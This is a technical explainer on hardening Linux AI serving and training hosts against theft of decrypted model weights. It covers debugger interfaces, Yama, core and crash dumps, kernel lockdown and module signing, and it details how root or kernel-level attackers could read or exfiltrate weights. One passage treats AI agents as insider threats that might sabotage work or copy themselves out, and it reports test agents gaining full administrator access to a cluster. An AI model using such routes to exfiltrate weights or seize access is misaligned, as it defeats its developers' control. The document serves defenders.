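# Host hardening to restrict memory access on AI serving and training nodes

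## Where decrypted weights sit on a host and who can read them

Host hardening means configuring a server to limit what people and programs with some access to it can do. On a server that runs AI models, the main thing to protect is usually the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them and knows the model's architecture can run the model elsewhere without the developer's safeguards. Developers encrypt weight files on disk and on the network, but the server has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, would remove that need. However, the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, judge it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models require in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025).

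A host, or node, is one physical server with its CPUs, memory, network cards and GPUs (the processors that do most of the arithmetic). While a host serves or trains a model, readable weights sit somewhere in its memory.

### From encrypted storage to GPU memory

When a host starts up to serve a model, the weights are in encrypted files on a local drive or in network storage. To decrypt them, the host first gets a key from a key management service, a separate system that holds keys and releases them under a policy. In stricter designs, the service first requires attestation, a signed hardware report of what software the machine booted. The key, typically only 32 bytes long, is then in the host's memory.

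The layer that decrypts the weights determines where they first appear in plaintext. With disk encryption, the kernel decrypts each block as it reads it from the drive and puts the plaintext in the page cache, where it keeps file contents in memory to avoid reading them from disk again. If the program that loads the weights decrypts them instead, the page cache holds only ciphertext, and the plaintext first appears in the program's own memory.

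The kernel keeps pages in the page cache until it needs the space for something else. GPU servers often have a terabyte or more of CPU memory, so a large part of a model, or all of it, can stay in the cache for days after loading. A program can avoid this by bypassing the cache when it reads the file.

The loading process gets the weights from the page cache. It either copies them into its own buffers or maps the file into its address space, in which case the process and the cache share the same physical pages. The GPU then fetches the weights into its own high-bandwidth memory by direct memory access (DMA), without the CPU copying them. DMA requires pinned memory, which is CPU memory fixed in place so that a device can read or write it directly. If the weights are not already in pinned memory, the GPU driver moves them through a small pinned buffer one chunk at a time.

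Only the GPU copy of the weights has to remain after loading, but the other copies often remain too. By default, Linux wipes a page of memory before giving it to another program, not when the first program frees it. Old weights can therefore stay in free memory, where the kernel can read them but ordinary programs cannot. Data can also linger in GPU memory. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, warns that poorly cleared GPU memory can expose one customer's data to the next. Some operators also deliberately keep a copy in CPU memory, either to restart quickly or because the model does not fit on the GPUs.

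A loader can shorten this list considerably by bypassing the page cache, decrypting in small chunks, overwriting each buffer after the transfer and then erasing the key. The main drawback is a slower restart, since nothing remains in CPU memory to reload from. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which the GPU or other accelerator decrypts the weights and the CPU only forwards ciphertext. If the accelerator cannot do this, a program on the CPU must handle the decrypted weights, and they propose running it in a separate protected environment, such as a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hardware protects from the host's kernel and administrators.

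### Training hosts hold more, and it keeps moving

A training host updates the weights at every step and stores much more alongside them than a serving host, which loads fixed weights once. In a common setup, each parameter takes 2 bytes for the working weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and 12 for the optimizer state, which consists of a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages used to compute the updates. At 16 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 16 TB. No single eight-GPU host holds that much in GPU memory, so the training software spreads it over many hosts.

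Splitting the weights across GPUs protects them less than it seems to. In fully sharded training, a widespread method, each GPU stores only a slice of the model but fetches each layer's complete weights in turn, uses them and discards them. In the pure form of the method, someone who can read one GPU's memory throughout a training step can see all of the model's weights.

Checkpoints, the snapshots from which a run restarts after a failure, can also put weights in CPU memory. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so training software saves checkpoints often. To avoid stalling the GPUs, it commonly copies weights and optimizer state into CPU memory first, then writes them to storage in the background. These copies reappear throughout a run, so clearing them once is not enough. A checkpoint is also a better target for a thief than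 live GPU memory, because its weights all come from the same step, while a slow read of live memory mixes weights from different steps. Late in training, however, each step changes the weights very little, so even such a mixture would probably be close to a working model.

### Why root and the kernel are different levels of power

Process isolation keeps one program out of another's memory. Each running program, or process, has its own set of addresses, which the CPU translates into physical locations using tables that the kernel maintains. A process can't address memory that its tables don't map. It also runs in user mode, in which the CPU blocks instructions that would change those tables or control devices. Kernel code runs in kernel mode, which allows those instructions. When a process needs a file or a network connection, it makes a system call, and the kernel checks whether the call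 is permitted before carrying it out.

A program running as root, the Linux administrator account, is still in user mode and still needs system calls. But the kernel approves almost all of root's calls, including calls to read another process's memory.

Linux divides root's power into about forty capabilities that an administrator can grant separately. CAP_SYS_PTRACE lets a process inspect others through ptrace, the system call that debuggers use. CAP_SYS_MODULE lets it load kernel modules, code that becomes part of the running kernel. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so many operations that granting it gives a process much of root's power. The root user inside a container (a packaged application that shares the host's kernel) normally has fewer than half of the capabilities. But on GPU nodes, the containers that install drivers or monitor hardware often run with all of them, and a flaw in one of these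 containers is about as useful to an attacker as a flaw in the host's own administration tools.

Kernel code can reach nearly all physical memory without a permission check, through a region of the kernel's address space called the direct map. Linux builds this region at boot so that the kernel can clear, copy or fill any page without setting up a special mapping. A page of weights in a serving process therefore has two addresses, a private one in that process and one in the direct map that works for any kernel code. The page cache, the pinned buffers and most free memory are also in the direct map. The memory of an ordinary plug-in GPU is not, and kernel code reaches it through the GPU driver.

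On a default Linux system, the distinction between root and the kernel hardly matters, because root can load a module that runs with the kernel's privileges. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if one kernel module isolates a process, another can disable or bypass the isolation, and they conclude that the isolation has to come from hardware. A less drastic response is to close root's routes into the kernel. Root then needs a kernel vulnerability to get in, so protections inside the kernel can offer some defense against root.

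### Four attackers

A memory protection can only be judged against a specific kind of attacker. The table lists four kinds that cover most cases and shows what each can read on an unhardened host.

| Attacker | Starting point | What is readable by default |
|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged | Code running as an ordinary user or inside a container | Its own processes, sometimes others under the same account, and any file its permissions allow |
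| Root | The administrator account, but no code in the kernel | Any process's memory and any mounted file; usually there is also a way into the kernel |
| Kernel-level | Code in the kernel, or free reading and writing of kernel memory | All ordinary CPU memory through the direct map, and GPU memory through the driver |
| Physical | Hands on the machine, perhaps with no login at all | Whatever sits in memory modules or crosses the wires to them, unless the hardware encrypts it |

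An attacker without elevated privileges can read the decrypted weights if a bug lets them run code inside the serving process. That code can read whatever the process can read, so barriers between processes don't protect the weights. The remaining obstacle is getting the data out of the data center.

Firmware fits the table less neatly. Guo and Tomlinson point to the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the motherboard that administrators use to restart and repair a server remotely. It works independently of the host's operating system and can change how the machine boots. Someone who takes it over may remotely gain kernel-level power without logging in as root.

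### How long a theft takes

The large size of weights helps the defender because they take longer to send, but how much it helps depends on the network speed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of mid-2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1 TB, or 125 GB on each of eight GPUs. At 100 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data center network card, sending the whole model takes 80 seconds and sending one GPU's share takes 10 seconds. The whole model takes a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second and more than nine days at 10 megabits per second.

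Brief access can therefore be enough to steal the weights. On a fast and open network, an engineer's two-minute emergency session as root lasts longer than the theft requires. If the host has fast local drives with enough free space, the thief doesn't need the network during the session, because they can copy the weights to those drives first and send them out slowly later.

An attacker can also build up a copy of the weights from small reads, taken over weeks and from different machines, because a deployed model's weights stay the same until the next release and are identical on every host serving it. How useful an incomplete copy is depends on how the software divided the model. If each GPU has a slice of every layer, one slice alone is close to useless, but a model built from many specialized sub-networks might still work tolerably with a few of them missing.

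The least an attacker can usefully read from a host is the 32-byte key, which is enough to decrypt the weights if they already have the encrypted file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept that operators may keep weights in less secure places, such as ordinary cloud storage, because the weights are encrypted. With disk encryption, the key normally stays in kernel memory for as long as the volume is in use.

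Limits on outgoing traffic are the main attempt to use the large size of the weights as a defense. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put preliminary limits on the environments where its weights reside. It expected to lower them over time until an attacker could hardly finish copying the weights before someone noticed, even after compromising much else. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls for a cap that hardware enforces, so that it holds even if every alarm fails. It explicitly assumes that the model is much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave. The cap doesn't protect the weights if an attacker can get the encrypted file from somewhere outside it, because then only the stolen key has to leave.

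### Who might gain a foothold

Outsiders usually have to gain access first, through stolen credentials, a compromised software package or an exposed service. Serving software is an attractive target because it processes untrusted input on the same machine as the weights, often in the same process. Guo and Tomlinson add that where several customers share hardware, an attacker could escape from a container or virtual machine to the host.

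Insiders such as employees, contractors and administrators may already have root for legitimate reasons, so controls that only keep outsiders from gaining root don't protect against them. Hardening against insiders has to restrict what root can do, or limit who can become root and for how long.

AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands, are a newer group. Guo and Tomlinson class them as insiders because of their autonomy. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct insider threat. Their first draft has no measures specific to this threat and relies on overlap with its defenses against states. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in internal cybersecurity tests gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. A short window of access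 is also less reassuring with agents, because software can use all 80 seconds.

### What RAND, NIST and the laboratories recommend

Published advice covers weights in storage more thoroughly than weights in memory. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research institute RAND, lists deployment controls that include encrypting weights at rest and in transit and restricting access by role. The full list in its appendix adds network segmentation, secure configuration, patching and guards at the door. None of these controls addresses weights already decrypted in a host's memory, though secure configuration could be read to include protecting them.

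RAND's earlier report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), defines five security levels, with levels 4 and 5 meant for models whose theft would be dangerous enough to attract states. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the report strongly recommends confidential computing at those two levels, when it is available. Confidential computing runs the model in an environment that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The environment must resist physical attack, generate and keep the encryption key itself, and run only prespecified, audited and signed code. Guo and Tomlinson also name confidential computing as the protection for data in use, but don't explain how to configure a host.

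Thiergart and colleagues, whose task force wants laboratories to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, set the most specific requirements. They assume the host will be compromised, so they require the accelerator to control access to its own memory and the host to be unable to override it "even with privileged access". The accelerator must cut off the host's access before decrypting incoming data and restore it only after encrypting any outgoing data. They also want protection against a compromised host that combines individually permitted operations to extract the weights. They say current products fall short because memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on a protected environment on the CPU, and because vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist.

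The laboratories disclose little about their own hosts. In May 2025, Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and a list of the only programs that staff machines may run. It has redacted the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI described a new architecture for its research clusters, designed on the assumption that any single compute node could be compromised. High-risk model code has to run in virtual machines that restrict access to the host, additional sensors on hosts monitor for attempts to gain privileges, and separate network controls are meant to contain a compromised node. The plan does not explain how OpenAI would keep an attacker with root on a serving node from reading the weights in that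 node's memory.

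## Debuggers, process-memory interfaces and core dumps

Linux has several official ways for one program to read another's memory, mainly for debugging. An attacker with the right permissions can use them to read decrypted weights without exploiting a bug. One setting blocks even root from using these interfaces until the next reboot. It doesn't cover crash dumps, which can contain the same memory and need separate settings.

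### Four ways to reach into another process

The oldest interface is ptrace, which lets one process attach to another as a debugger, stop it, read and write its memory and change its registers. The path /proc/pid/mem, where "pid" is the target's process number, presents the target's memory as a file. The system call process_vm_readv copies memory from one process to another without stopping the target.

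The fourth interface, pidfd_getfd, copies a file descriptor from another process without the target's cooperation, instead of reading its memory. A file descriptor is the handle through which a process uses an open file or connection. If a serving process still has its weight file open on an encrypted disk, an attacker can read the plaintext through the copied descriptor, because the kernel decrypts whatever they read.

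Weights on a plug-in GPU are usually outside the serving process's CPU address space, so reading that process's memory doesn't reveal them. But an attacker who can attach to the process with ptrace can make it run code that copies the weights back from the GPU, which the process is already allowed to do. Erasing every CPU copy of the weights after loading therefore doesn't stop such an attacker.

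### The permission check

All four interfaces depend on the same check in the kernel. A process may always access itself. For any other target, according to Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)*, part of the standard Linux reference documentation, the kernel goes through these steps:

1. **User identity.** The caller's user and group IDs must match all of the target's, unless the caller has CAP_SYS_PTRACE.
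2. **The dumpable flag.** Every process has this flag, which also determines whether a crash may produce a core dump. If its value is anything but 1, the kernel refuses, again unless the caller has CAP_SYS_PTRACE.
3. **Capabilities.** The caller must have every capability that the target has, or CAP_SYS_PTRACE.
4. **Security modules.** Optional kernel components such as SELinux and Yama can still refuse a caller who has passed the other steps.

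CAP_SYS_PTRACE satisfies the first three steps, so only a security module can stop root.

The basic defense against an unprivileged attacker is to run the serving process under an account that nothing else uses. Clearing the process's dumpable flag adds a second barrier, against other processes under that account. The flag is normally 1, but Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_DUMPABLE(2const)* (2026) lists several events after which the kernel resets it, by default to 0. One is a change of the process's effective user, since a process that used to be privileged may still have secrets in memory. A serving program can also clear the flag itself without slowing down.

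The kernel's check has two levels. The stricter attach-type check applies to ptrace attachment and, according to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_mem(5)*, *process_vm_readv(2)* and *pidfd_getfd(2)*, to the other three interfaces. The weaker read-type check covers details such as a process's environment variables. According to documentation by the kernel developer Nakryiko, CAP_PERFMON, a capability meant for performance monitoring, is enough to read those details but not the memory file. Operators often pass secrets to programs in environment variables. If one of those secrets is the decryption key, a monitoring agent that can't read the weights could still read the key.

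### Yama and what it denies to root

Yama is a security module that restricts attach-type access across the host. Its ptrace_scope setting has four levels, which the *Yama* page of the Linux kernel documentation defines as follows.

| Level | Who may attach | What it denies to root |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any process under the same account, if the target is dumpable | Nothing |
| 1 | Ancestors of the target, a debugger that the target has named, or a process with CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Nothing |
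| 2 | Only a process with CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Nothing |
| 3 | Nobody | All attachment |

Level 3 blocks all four interfaces, since each makes an attach-type check, and nobody can then change the setting without a reboot. Root can undo level 2 with one command. Qualys' *CVE-2026-46333* (2026), a blog post by a US security company, describes any increase as irreversible until a reboot. However, the kernel documentation describes only level 3 as locked, and a reader replied to the post that they had lowered level 2 back to 1 on Ubuntu.

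Level 3 does not stop an attacker with kernel-level access, who can overwrite the setting in memory, and root can often gain that access by loading a module. If root can edit the startup configuration, the protection may also disappear at the next reboot. The kernel checks permission when a process opens /proc/pid/mem, not at every read, so a descriptor that an attacker opened before level 3 was set keeps working. Administrators should therefore set level 3 before the serving process starts.

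Levels 1 and 2 give weaker protection to processes in a user namespace, which gives a container its own set of users, so that root inside it is an ordinary user outside. According to the Linux man-pages, the account that created the namespace has every capability over the processes inside, including CAP_SYS_PTRACE. If an operator sandboxes a serving process this way, other programs running under that account on the host can trace it.

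The main drawback is that debugging becomes harder. At level 2, engineers need root to attach a debugger even to their own processes, and at level 3 they can't attach one at all. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-004 Process Exit Race Condition* (2026), a security bulletin from the Linux vendor, describes level 2 as suitable for most production environments and recommends extensive testing before using level 3.

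Training hosts can also lose performance. Libraries for MPI, a standard for passing messages between the processes of a parallel job, can use process_vm_readv to move data within a host, and fall back to slower copying if the kernel blocks the call. PyTorch, the most common framework for training models, uses pidfd_getfd in one of its memory-allocation modes to share GPU memory between processes. Both calls can fail even at level 1, because a job's worker processes are usually siblings rather than ancestors and descendants.

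### CVE-2026-46333, a gap in the check

Qualys' *Logic bug in the Linux kernel's __ptrace_may_access() function (CVE-2026-46333)* (May 2026) described a flaw that had been in the permission check since November 2016. When a process exits, the kernel releases its memory shortly before closing its files. The kernel stored the dumpable flag with the memory, and once the memory was gone, it skipped the check of that flag instead of refusing access.

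During this short interval, an unprivileged attacker could use pidfd_getfd to copy open file descriptors from a process that had started with extra privileges and then switched to the attacker's account. Qualys built four exploits, each against a different program, and tested them on default installations.

| Program | What the attacker gained | Where the exploit worked |
|---|---|---|
| chage | The system's password hashes | Debian 13; Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04; Fedora 43 and 44 |
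| ssh-keysign | The host's private SSH keys | Debian 13; Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04 |
| pkexec | Commands as root, if a user is logged in at the machine itself | Debian 13; Ubuntu Desktop 24.04 and 26.04; Fedora Workstation 43 and 44 |
| accounts-daemon | Commands as root | Debian 13; Fedora Workstation 43 and 44 |

The kernel skipped the check only after releasing the process's memory, so the bug exposed open files and connections but not memory. Two of the exploits still led to root, which can ordinarily read other processes' memory. Both rely on programs that Qualys describes as standard on desktop distributions. On a GPU server without desktop software, attackers were more likely to get password hashes and SSH keys, though Qualys didn't search systematically for other vulnerable programs.

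Raising ptrace_scope blocked the public exploits because the kernel skipped only the dumpable step and still ran the security modules' checks. Level 1 didn't stop the first three exploits, because the attacker had started the target program and was therefore its parent. It stopped the attack on accounts-daemon, so Ubuntu, where level 1 is the default, was protected from that exploit. Level 2 requires CAP_SYS_PTRACE, which an unprivileged attacker doesn't have. Gonzalez (2026), in *Re*, a reply on a public security mailing list, also reported from tests that levels 2 and 3 should stop the attack. Red Hat cautions that there may be other ways to exploit the flaw without ptrace, and that only the kernel update fixes it fully.

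The fix makes the kernel remember the flag's last value after a process has released its memory, according to *CVE-2026-46333* (2026), an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database. Linux developers published the fix on May 14, and someone outside Qualys soon derived a working exploit from it, before the distributions had finished preparing their updates. Hosts already at level 2 were protected from the public exploits during those days.

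### What proc_mem.force_override restricts

Programs mark some of their memory, especially their code, as read-only. Writes through /proc/pid/mem traditionally ignore that marking. Debuggers rely on this to insert breakpoints, but attackers can use it to replace a running program's code.

Ratiu's *[PATCH v6 2/2] proc* (2024), a proposed kernel change, would have let administrators block even reads of this file. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, rejected that approach in favor of a simpler and narrower setting, proc_mem.force_override. The value "always" keeps the traditional behavior. With "ptrace", only a currently attached debugger can override memory permissions, and with "never", nobody can through this file. An administrator chooses the value at boot, and root can't change it afterward through any normal interface. Ratiu kept "always" as the default because the stricter values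 can break GDB, the standard Linux debugger.

Even with "never", a process that passes the attach-type check can read any page that the target itself can read, including decrypted weights. The setting only makes it harder to take over a process by rewriting its code. But as the kernel maintainer Brauner pointed out in *[PATCH 2/3] proc* (2026), writes made through ptrace still override memory permissions.

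Horn, in *[PATCH 0/3] proc,security,selinux*, reports that Google's Project Zero team used the override in a remote exploit of a Pixel phone. The proposed patches would let SELinux forbid a process from overriding permissions on its own memory.

### Core dumps and kernel crash dumps

A core dump is a copy of a process's memory that the kernel saves when the process crashes. The kernel makes the copy itself, without an attach-type check, so Yama level 3 doesn't prevent it. A root attacker who can't attach to the serving process can therefore crash it and read the dump. Level 3 does block the gcore command, which attaches to a process to dump its memory without crashing it.

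The usual way to disable core dumps is to set their size limit to zero. But Linux man-pages' *core(5)* (2026) explains that the kernel ignores this limit when it pipes dumps to a program, as it does on many systems that use the service manager systemd. The limit then applies only if that program enforces it. The program runs as root on the host even if the crash happened in a container, so memory from the container ends up outside it.

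By default, a core dump includes memory that a program has allocated for itself but leaves out files that it has mapped. The dump therefore omits weights that the loader maps from a file on an encrypted disk, but includes weights that the loader decrypts into its own buffers to keep them out of the page cache. Root can change which kinds of memory are dumped for a running process. A program can also mark particular buffers for exclusion, and root's settings don't override this.

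Core dumps never contain device memory that a process has mapped, so they omit weights on a plug-in GPU. Ordinary memory that a program has pinned stays in the dump, but whether pinned buffers allocated by the GPU driver appear depends on how the driver mapped them.

A kernel crash dump covers the whole host. On Linux the usual mechanism is kdump, which reserves some memory at boot and loads a second kernel into it. If the main kernel crashes, the second one starts and saves the memory the first one left behind. Root can trigger this by crashing the machine deliberately.

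Administrators usually filter kernel crash dumps, because a full copy of a terabyte of memory is slow to write and hard to store. A common filter drops free pages, the page cache and the memory of user programs, which removes nearly all copies of the weights. But it keeps the kernel's own data, which includes the encryption key if the disk is encrypted, so a filtered dump of a few gigabytes can be enough to decrypt a stolen weight file. Like core dumps, kernel crash dumps normally omit the memory of a plug-in GPU. Operators of machines whose CPU and GPU share one memory system should test what their dumps contain.

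The table shows which of these restrictions root can reverse on a running host, assuming that root can't run code in the kernel.

| Restriction | Can root reverse it without a reboot? |
|---|---|
| Core size limit of zero | Yes |
| A system-wide setting that discards core dumps | Yes |
| Dumpable flag cleared by the serving program | Not in the running process at Yama level 3, but root can restart the program in a modified form |
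| Kernel built without core-dump support | No |
| No memory reserved for kdump | No, root has to change the boot settings and restart |
| kexec_load_disabled, which blocks loading another kernel | No |

An operator who wants crash reports can load a second kernel that strictly filters what it saves, then turn on kexec_load_disabled. Root can still crash the machine, but can't first replace that kernel with one that saves everything.

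### Debugging and sharing GPU memory

cuda-gdb, the debugger for NVIDIA's GPU programming platform CUDA, can read the GPU memory that holds the weights. To attach to a running program, it must first attach to the program's CPU process, so Yama's restrictions apply. At level 1, engineers normally have to run it as root or lower the setting. Level 3 blocks it even for root.

CUDA can also write its own core dumps. A full dump includes the GPU's main memory, which Linux core dumps omit, and therefore the weights. A lightweight dump leaves memory contents out. The feature is off by default, but root can turn it on by restarting the serving program with different environment variables, so a GPU dump is about as easy for root to obtain as an ordinary core dump. Another NVIDIA tool, cuda-checkpoint, suspends a program by moving its GPU memory into CPU memory, where the weights are again exposed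 to CPU-side reads.

Processes can share GPU memory without a debugger. With CUDA's inter-process sharing, one process exports an allocation as a handle, and another uses the handle to map the same GPU memory. Serving software does this to exchange data between GPUs, and some reinforcement-learning systems use it to pass updated weights from the training process to the serving process. A process shares only the allocations it chooses to export. In CUDA's newer interface, the handle can be a file descriptor, so an attacker who passes the attach-type check could copy it with pidfd_getfd and map the weights directly. Yama level 3 prevents that copy, but it doesn't stop a process that legitimately received a handle from misusing it.

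A process has to open the NVIDIA driver's device files to use a GPU. By default, any user on the host can open them, although container software normally exposes only the GPUs that an administrator has assigned. Opening a device file lets an attacker send requests to a large and complex driver, so it makes sense to restrict the files to the serving account. Opening one doesn't reveal another process's weights, because the driver and the GPU give each process its own address space. Root can open the files regardless of their permissions. On an unhardened host, root can also try to bypass the driver by mapping the GPU's control registers and memory window directly, which kernel lockdown prevents.

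## Kernel lockdown modes

Kernel lockdown is a Linux feature that denies even root certain ways to change the running kernel or read its memory. It is meant to stop an attacker with root from gaining kernel-level access through interfaces that Linux provides on purpose. Lockdown doesn't cover the memory of ordinary programs, so on its own it leaves decrypted weights readable. An AI host still needs it to keep root from using kernel access to undo restrictions such as Yama's level 3.

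### Closing root's official routes into the kernel

Matthew Garrett, a security developer now at NVIDIA who spent seven years getting lockdown into Linux, explained its purpose in a 2020 blog post. Root had always been able to change the kernel, most easily by loading a module or writing to /dev/mem, which exposes physical memory. Less obvious methods included replacing the ACPI tables, which describe the hardware, with ones that make the kernel overwrite parts of itself. This mattered little until Secure Boot, in which the firmware starts only signed software, became common. Checking the kernel's signature at boot achieves much less if root can then patch the kernel and install a program that repeats the patch after every restart.

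Linux developers merged kernel lockdown in version 5.4, in 2019. David Howells, the Red Hat developer who wrote its core code, argued in a 2018 mailing-list debate, *Kernel lockdown for secure boot*, that requiring signed modules is pointless if root can write to /dev/mem. Root could then replace the verification keys in memory or switch off the check. Most distributions keep ordinary memory out of /dev/mem, but the file can still expose device registers.

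### Integrity and confidentiality

Integrity mode stops root from changing the running kernel. Confidentiality mode keeps those restrictions and also limits reading kernel memory, which may hold secrets that even root shouldn't see. The table follows the classification in *Linux Hardening*, documentation from the US monitoring company Datadog.

| What root tries to use | Integrity mode | Confidentiality mode |
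|---|---|---|
| Unsigned kernel modules | Blocked | Blocked |
| Unsigned kernels started with kexec | Blocked | Blocked |
| /dev/mem | Blocked | Blocked |
| Direct access to PCI devices and I/O ports | Blocked | Blocked |
| Changes to the CPU's model-specific registers | Blocked | Blocked |
| Replacement ACPI tables | Blocked | Blocked |
| Hibernation | Blocked | Blocked |
| debugfs, a file system of kernel debugging controls | Restricted | Restricted |
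| /proc/kcore, which presents kernel memory as a file | Allowed | Blocked |
| kprobes, which insert probes into running kernel code | Allowed | Blocked |
| tracefs, the interface to kernel tracing | Allowed | Blocked |
| Reads of kernel memory by eBPF programs or a kernel debugger | Allowed | Blocked |
| Some uses of perf, a performance tool | Allowed | Blocked |

Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)* (2026) has a similar list, not divided by mode. It includes some smaller routes, such as ACPI error injection, certain serial-port settings and module parameters that give a driver hardware addresses directly.

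Kexec starts a new kernel from the running one without returning to the firmware. Without a signature check, root could use it to replace a verified kernel with any other. The limit on PCI devices prevents root from programming a device to overwrite the kernel in memory by DMA. It also prevents root from bypassing the driver to access GPU memory directly.

For weights, the most important difference between the modes is access to /proc/kcore. The file includes the direct map, so in integrity mode root can use it to read the page cache, the serving process's buffers and the disk encryption key. Setting Yama to level 3 stops root from reading this CPU memory with a debugger, but not through /proc/kcore, because reading that file doesn't require attaching to a process.

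### What root can still read in confidentiality mode

In the 2018 debate, the kernel developer Andy Lutomirski doubted that protecting the kernel from root achieved much. He imagined an attacker who takes over a web server and steals millions of customer records by making the server query its database. The attacker uses the keys in the kernel without having to read them. Similarly, once a host has mounted an encrypted disk, root can read the weights stored on it without reading the disk's key.

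Howells replied that he was thinking mainly of keys, such as the one for an encrypted disk. He accepted that programs must be able to see the data they work with, and noted that "ptrace() exists".

The current source code confirms this. Howells's code registers a single hook with the kernel's security framework, which the kernel calls wherever one of lockdown's restrictions applies. Lockdown doesn't register the ptrace hook that Yama uses to refuse access, and the manual's list of restrictions doesn't include ptrace. All four process-memory interfaces therefore work as usual even in confidentiality mode, and root can still reach the weights on the GPU through ptrace.

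The next table shows how the two modes combine with Yama level 3, assuming that root has no kernel exploit.

| Root's route to the weights | Integrity | Confidentiality | Confidentiality and Yama level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned kernel module | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| /proc/kcore | Open | Closed | Closed |
| ptrace and /proc/pid/mem | Open | Open | Closed |
| Core dump of the serving process | Open | Open | Open |
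| Crash dump of the whole host | Open | Open | Open |
| Weight file on a mounted disk | Open | Open | Open |

Under lockdown, root can still read memory through a crash dump if the host reserves memory for a crash kernel. Lockdown checks the signature of the kernel that kexec loads, but not the startup programs loaded with it, so root can choose what a correctly signed crash kernel saves. The kexec_load_disabled setting prevents this.

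Confidentiality mode makes the disk key harder to steal only if the encryption software stores the key in the kernel's keyring in a form that programs can't read back. Some older setups give root the key on request, and lockdown doesn't prevent that.

### Turning lockdown on and keeping it on

An operator can set the mode when building the kernel, with a boot parameter, or by writing to a file on a running host. The kernel only accepts a change to a stricter mode, so root can't lift lockdown without a reboot. An early version let someone at the keyboard lift it with a key combination. Developers removed this feature before lockdown was merged, but the manual still described it, which confused users, as frazier noted in *[PATCH] kernel_lockdown.7* (2021). An attacker with kernel-level access can easily lift lockdown, since the mode is an ordinary variable in kernel memory.

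Datadog's guide lists Secure Boot as a prerequisite for lockdown, but the code does not require it. Secure Boot also does not turn lockdown on in the mainline kernel, the version that Linus Torvalds releases. The manual said that it did until Ross (2026), in *[PATCH] man/man7/kernel_lockdown.7* proposed removing the claim, explaining that it was true of Fedora but that Torvalds had rejected this behavior for mainline. Nicolas Bouchinet, one of lockdown's two maintainers, confirmed this in reply.

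Several distributions, including Debian, patch the kernel so that it locks down when it boots under Secure Boot. Ignatov (2026), in *[PATCH 2/6] security* adapted Fedora's patches for ALT Linux. Secure Boot does not trigger lockdown in a kernel built from mainline source, so a company that builds its own has to choose a mode itself.

Even on a distribution with such a patch, administrators should check the mode on each host. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-1272 Detail* (2026) reports that Fedora kernels from version 6.12 left lockdown off without warning. Root could load unsigned modules on machines whose owners had reason to think Secure Boot prevented it. Bouchinet blamed the way distributions had patched the feature into early startup code.

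He made that point in July 2025, when the developer Hamza Mahfooz proposed adding the Secure Boot connection to mainline. Bouchinet objected that users who wanted to turn off lockdown would have to turn off Secure Boot as well. Adding a boot parameter to turn off lockdown would create a different problem, because most distributions don't protect their boot parameters from tampering, so root could change them and restart. He recommended setting lockdown in the boot parameters and protecting those with a unified kernel image, a single signed file that also contains the kernel and its startup programs. Without such protection, root can remove lockdown by rebooting with different parameters.

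### Signing NVIDIA's modules

NVIDIA's driver comes as modules separate from the Linux kernel source, and each module needs a valid signature to load on a locked-down host. The same rule applies to other add-on modules common on GPU nodes, such as vendors' network drivers and clients for parallel file systems. According to the Linux man-pages, the only exception is for modules validated by IMA, a subsystem that checks files before the kernel uses them.

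Some distributions supply signed NVIDIA modules. Otherwise, the operator compiles the modules and signs them with a private key whose matching public key the host trusts. Many automatic setups keep the private key on the host so they can rebuild and sign the driver after each kernel update. Anyone with root access can then use the key to sign a malicious module, which defeats lockdown. Building and signing modules on a separate machine is much safer.

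A signature shows who approved a module, but it doesn't make the module safe. Once loaded, NVIDIA's driver runs with full kernel privileges, and a flaw in it can give an attacker the same privileges. Under *The Linux Kernel threat model* (Linux kernel documentation, 2026), flaws in modules from outside the kernel source don't count as kernel vulnerabilities and should be reported to the vendor. Operators therefore have to follow NVIDIA's security bulletins as well as the kernel's.

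Root may also be able to load an older driver with a known flaw, if its signature is still valid and it is compatible with the running kernel. GPU nodes rarely need new modules after startup, so an operator can load the required ones at boot and then set modules_disabled, which blocks all further modules, including signed ones, until the next reboot.

### Garrett's case against confidentiality mode

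Confidentiality mode is meant to protect particular secrets, such as Garrett's example of a signing key that the kernel uses to detect file changes made while the machine is off. But Linux has no reliable way to mark which parts of kernel memory hold secrets, so the mode has to block access to all of it. That breaks the tracing and probing tools that engineers use to diagnose a slow or malfunctioning kernel.

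Garrett proposed three ways to deal with this:

1. **Mark the secrets.** The kernel could tag memory that holds secrets and restrict only that. He thought this was probably the best long-term answer, but he had tried something similar for ordinary programs and found it hard.
2. **Exempt trusted tools.** SELinux, a mandatory access control system, could apply the restrictions to most processes and exempt a few, while signatures ensured that only approved programs ran with the exemption. He considered this possible but laborious. SELinux's developers have since removed its lockdown controls.
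3. **Leave the mode off in general-purpose distributions.** People who need it can turn it on themselves and accept the consequences.

He recommended leaving it off because the drawbacks were too great for most users. Datadog also advises integrity mode in production, since an engineer who needs a debugging tool can't switch from confidentiality mode to a less restrictive mode without a reboot.

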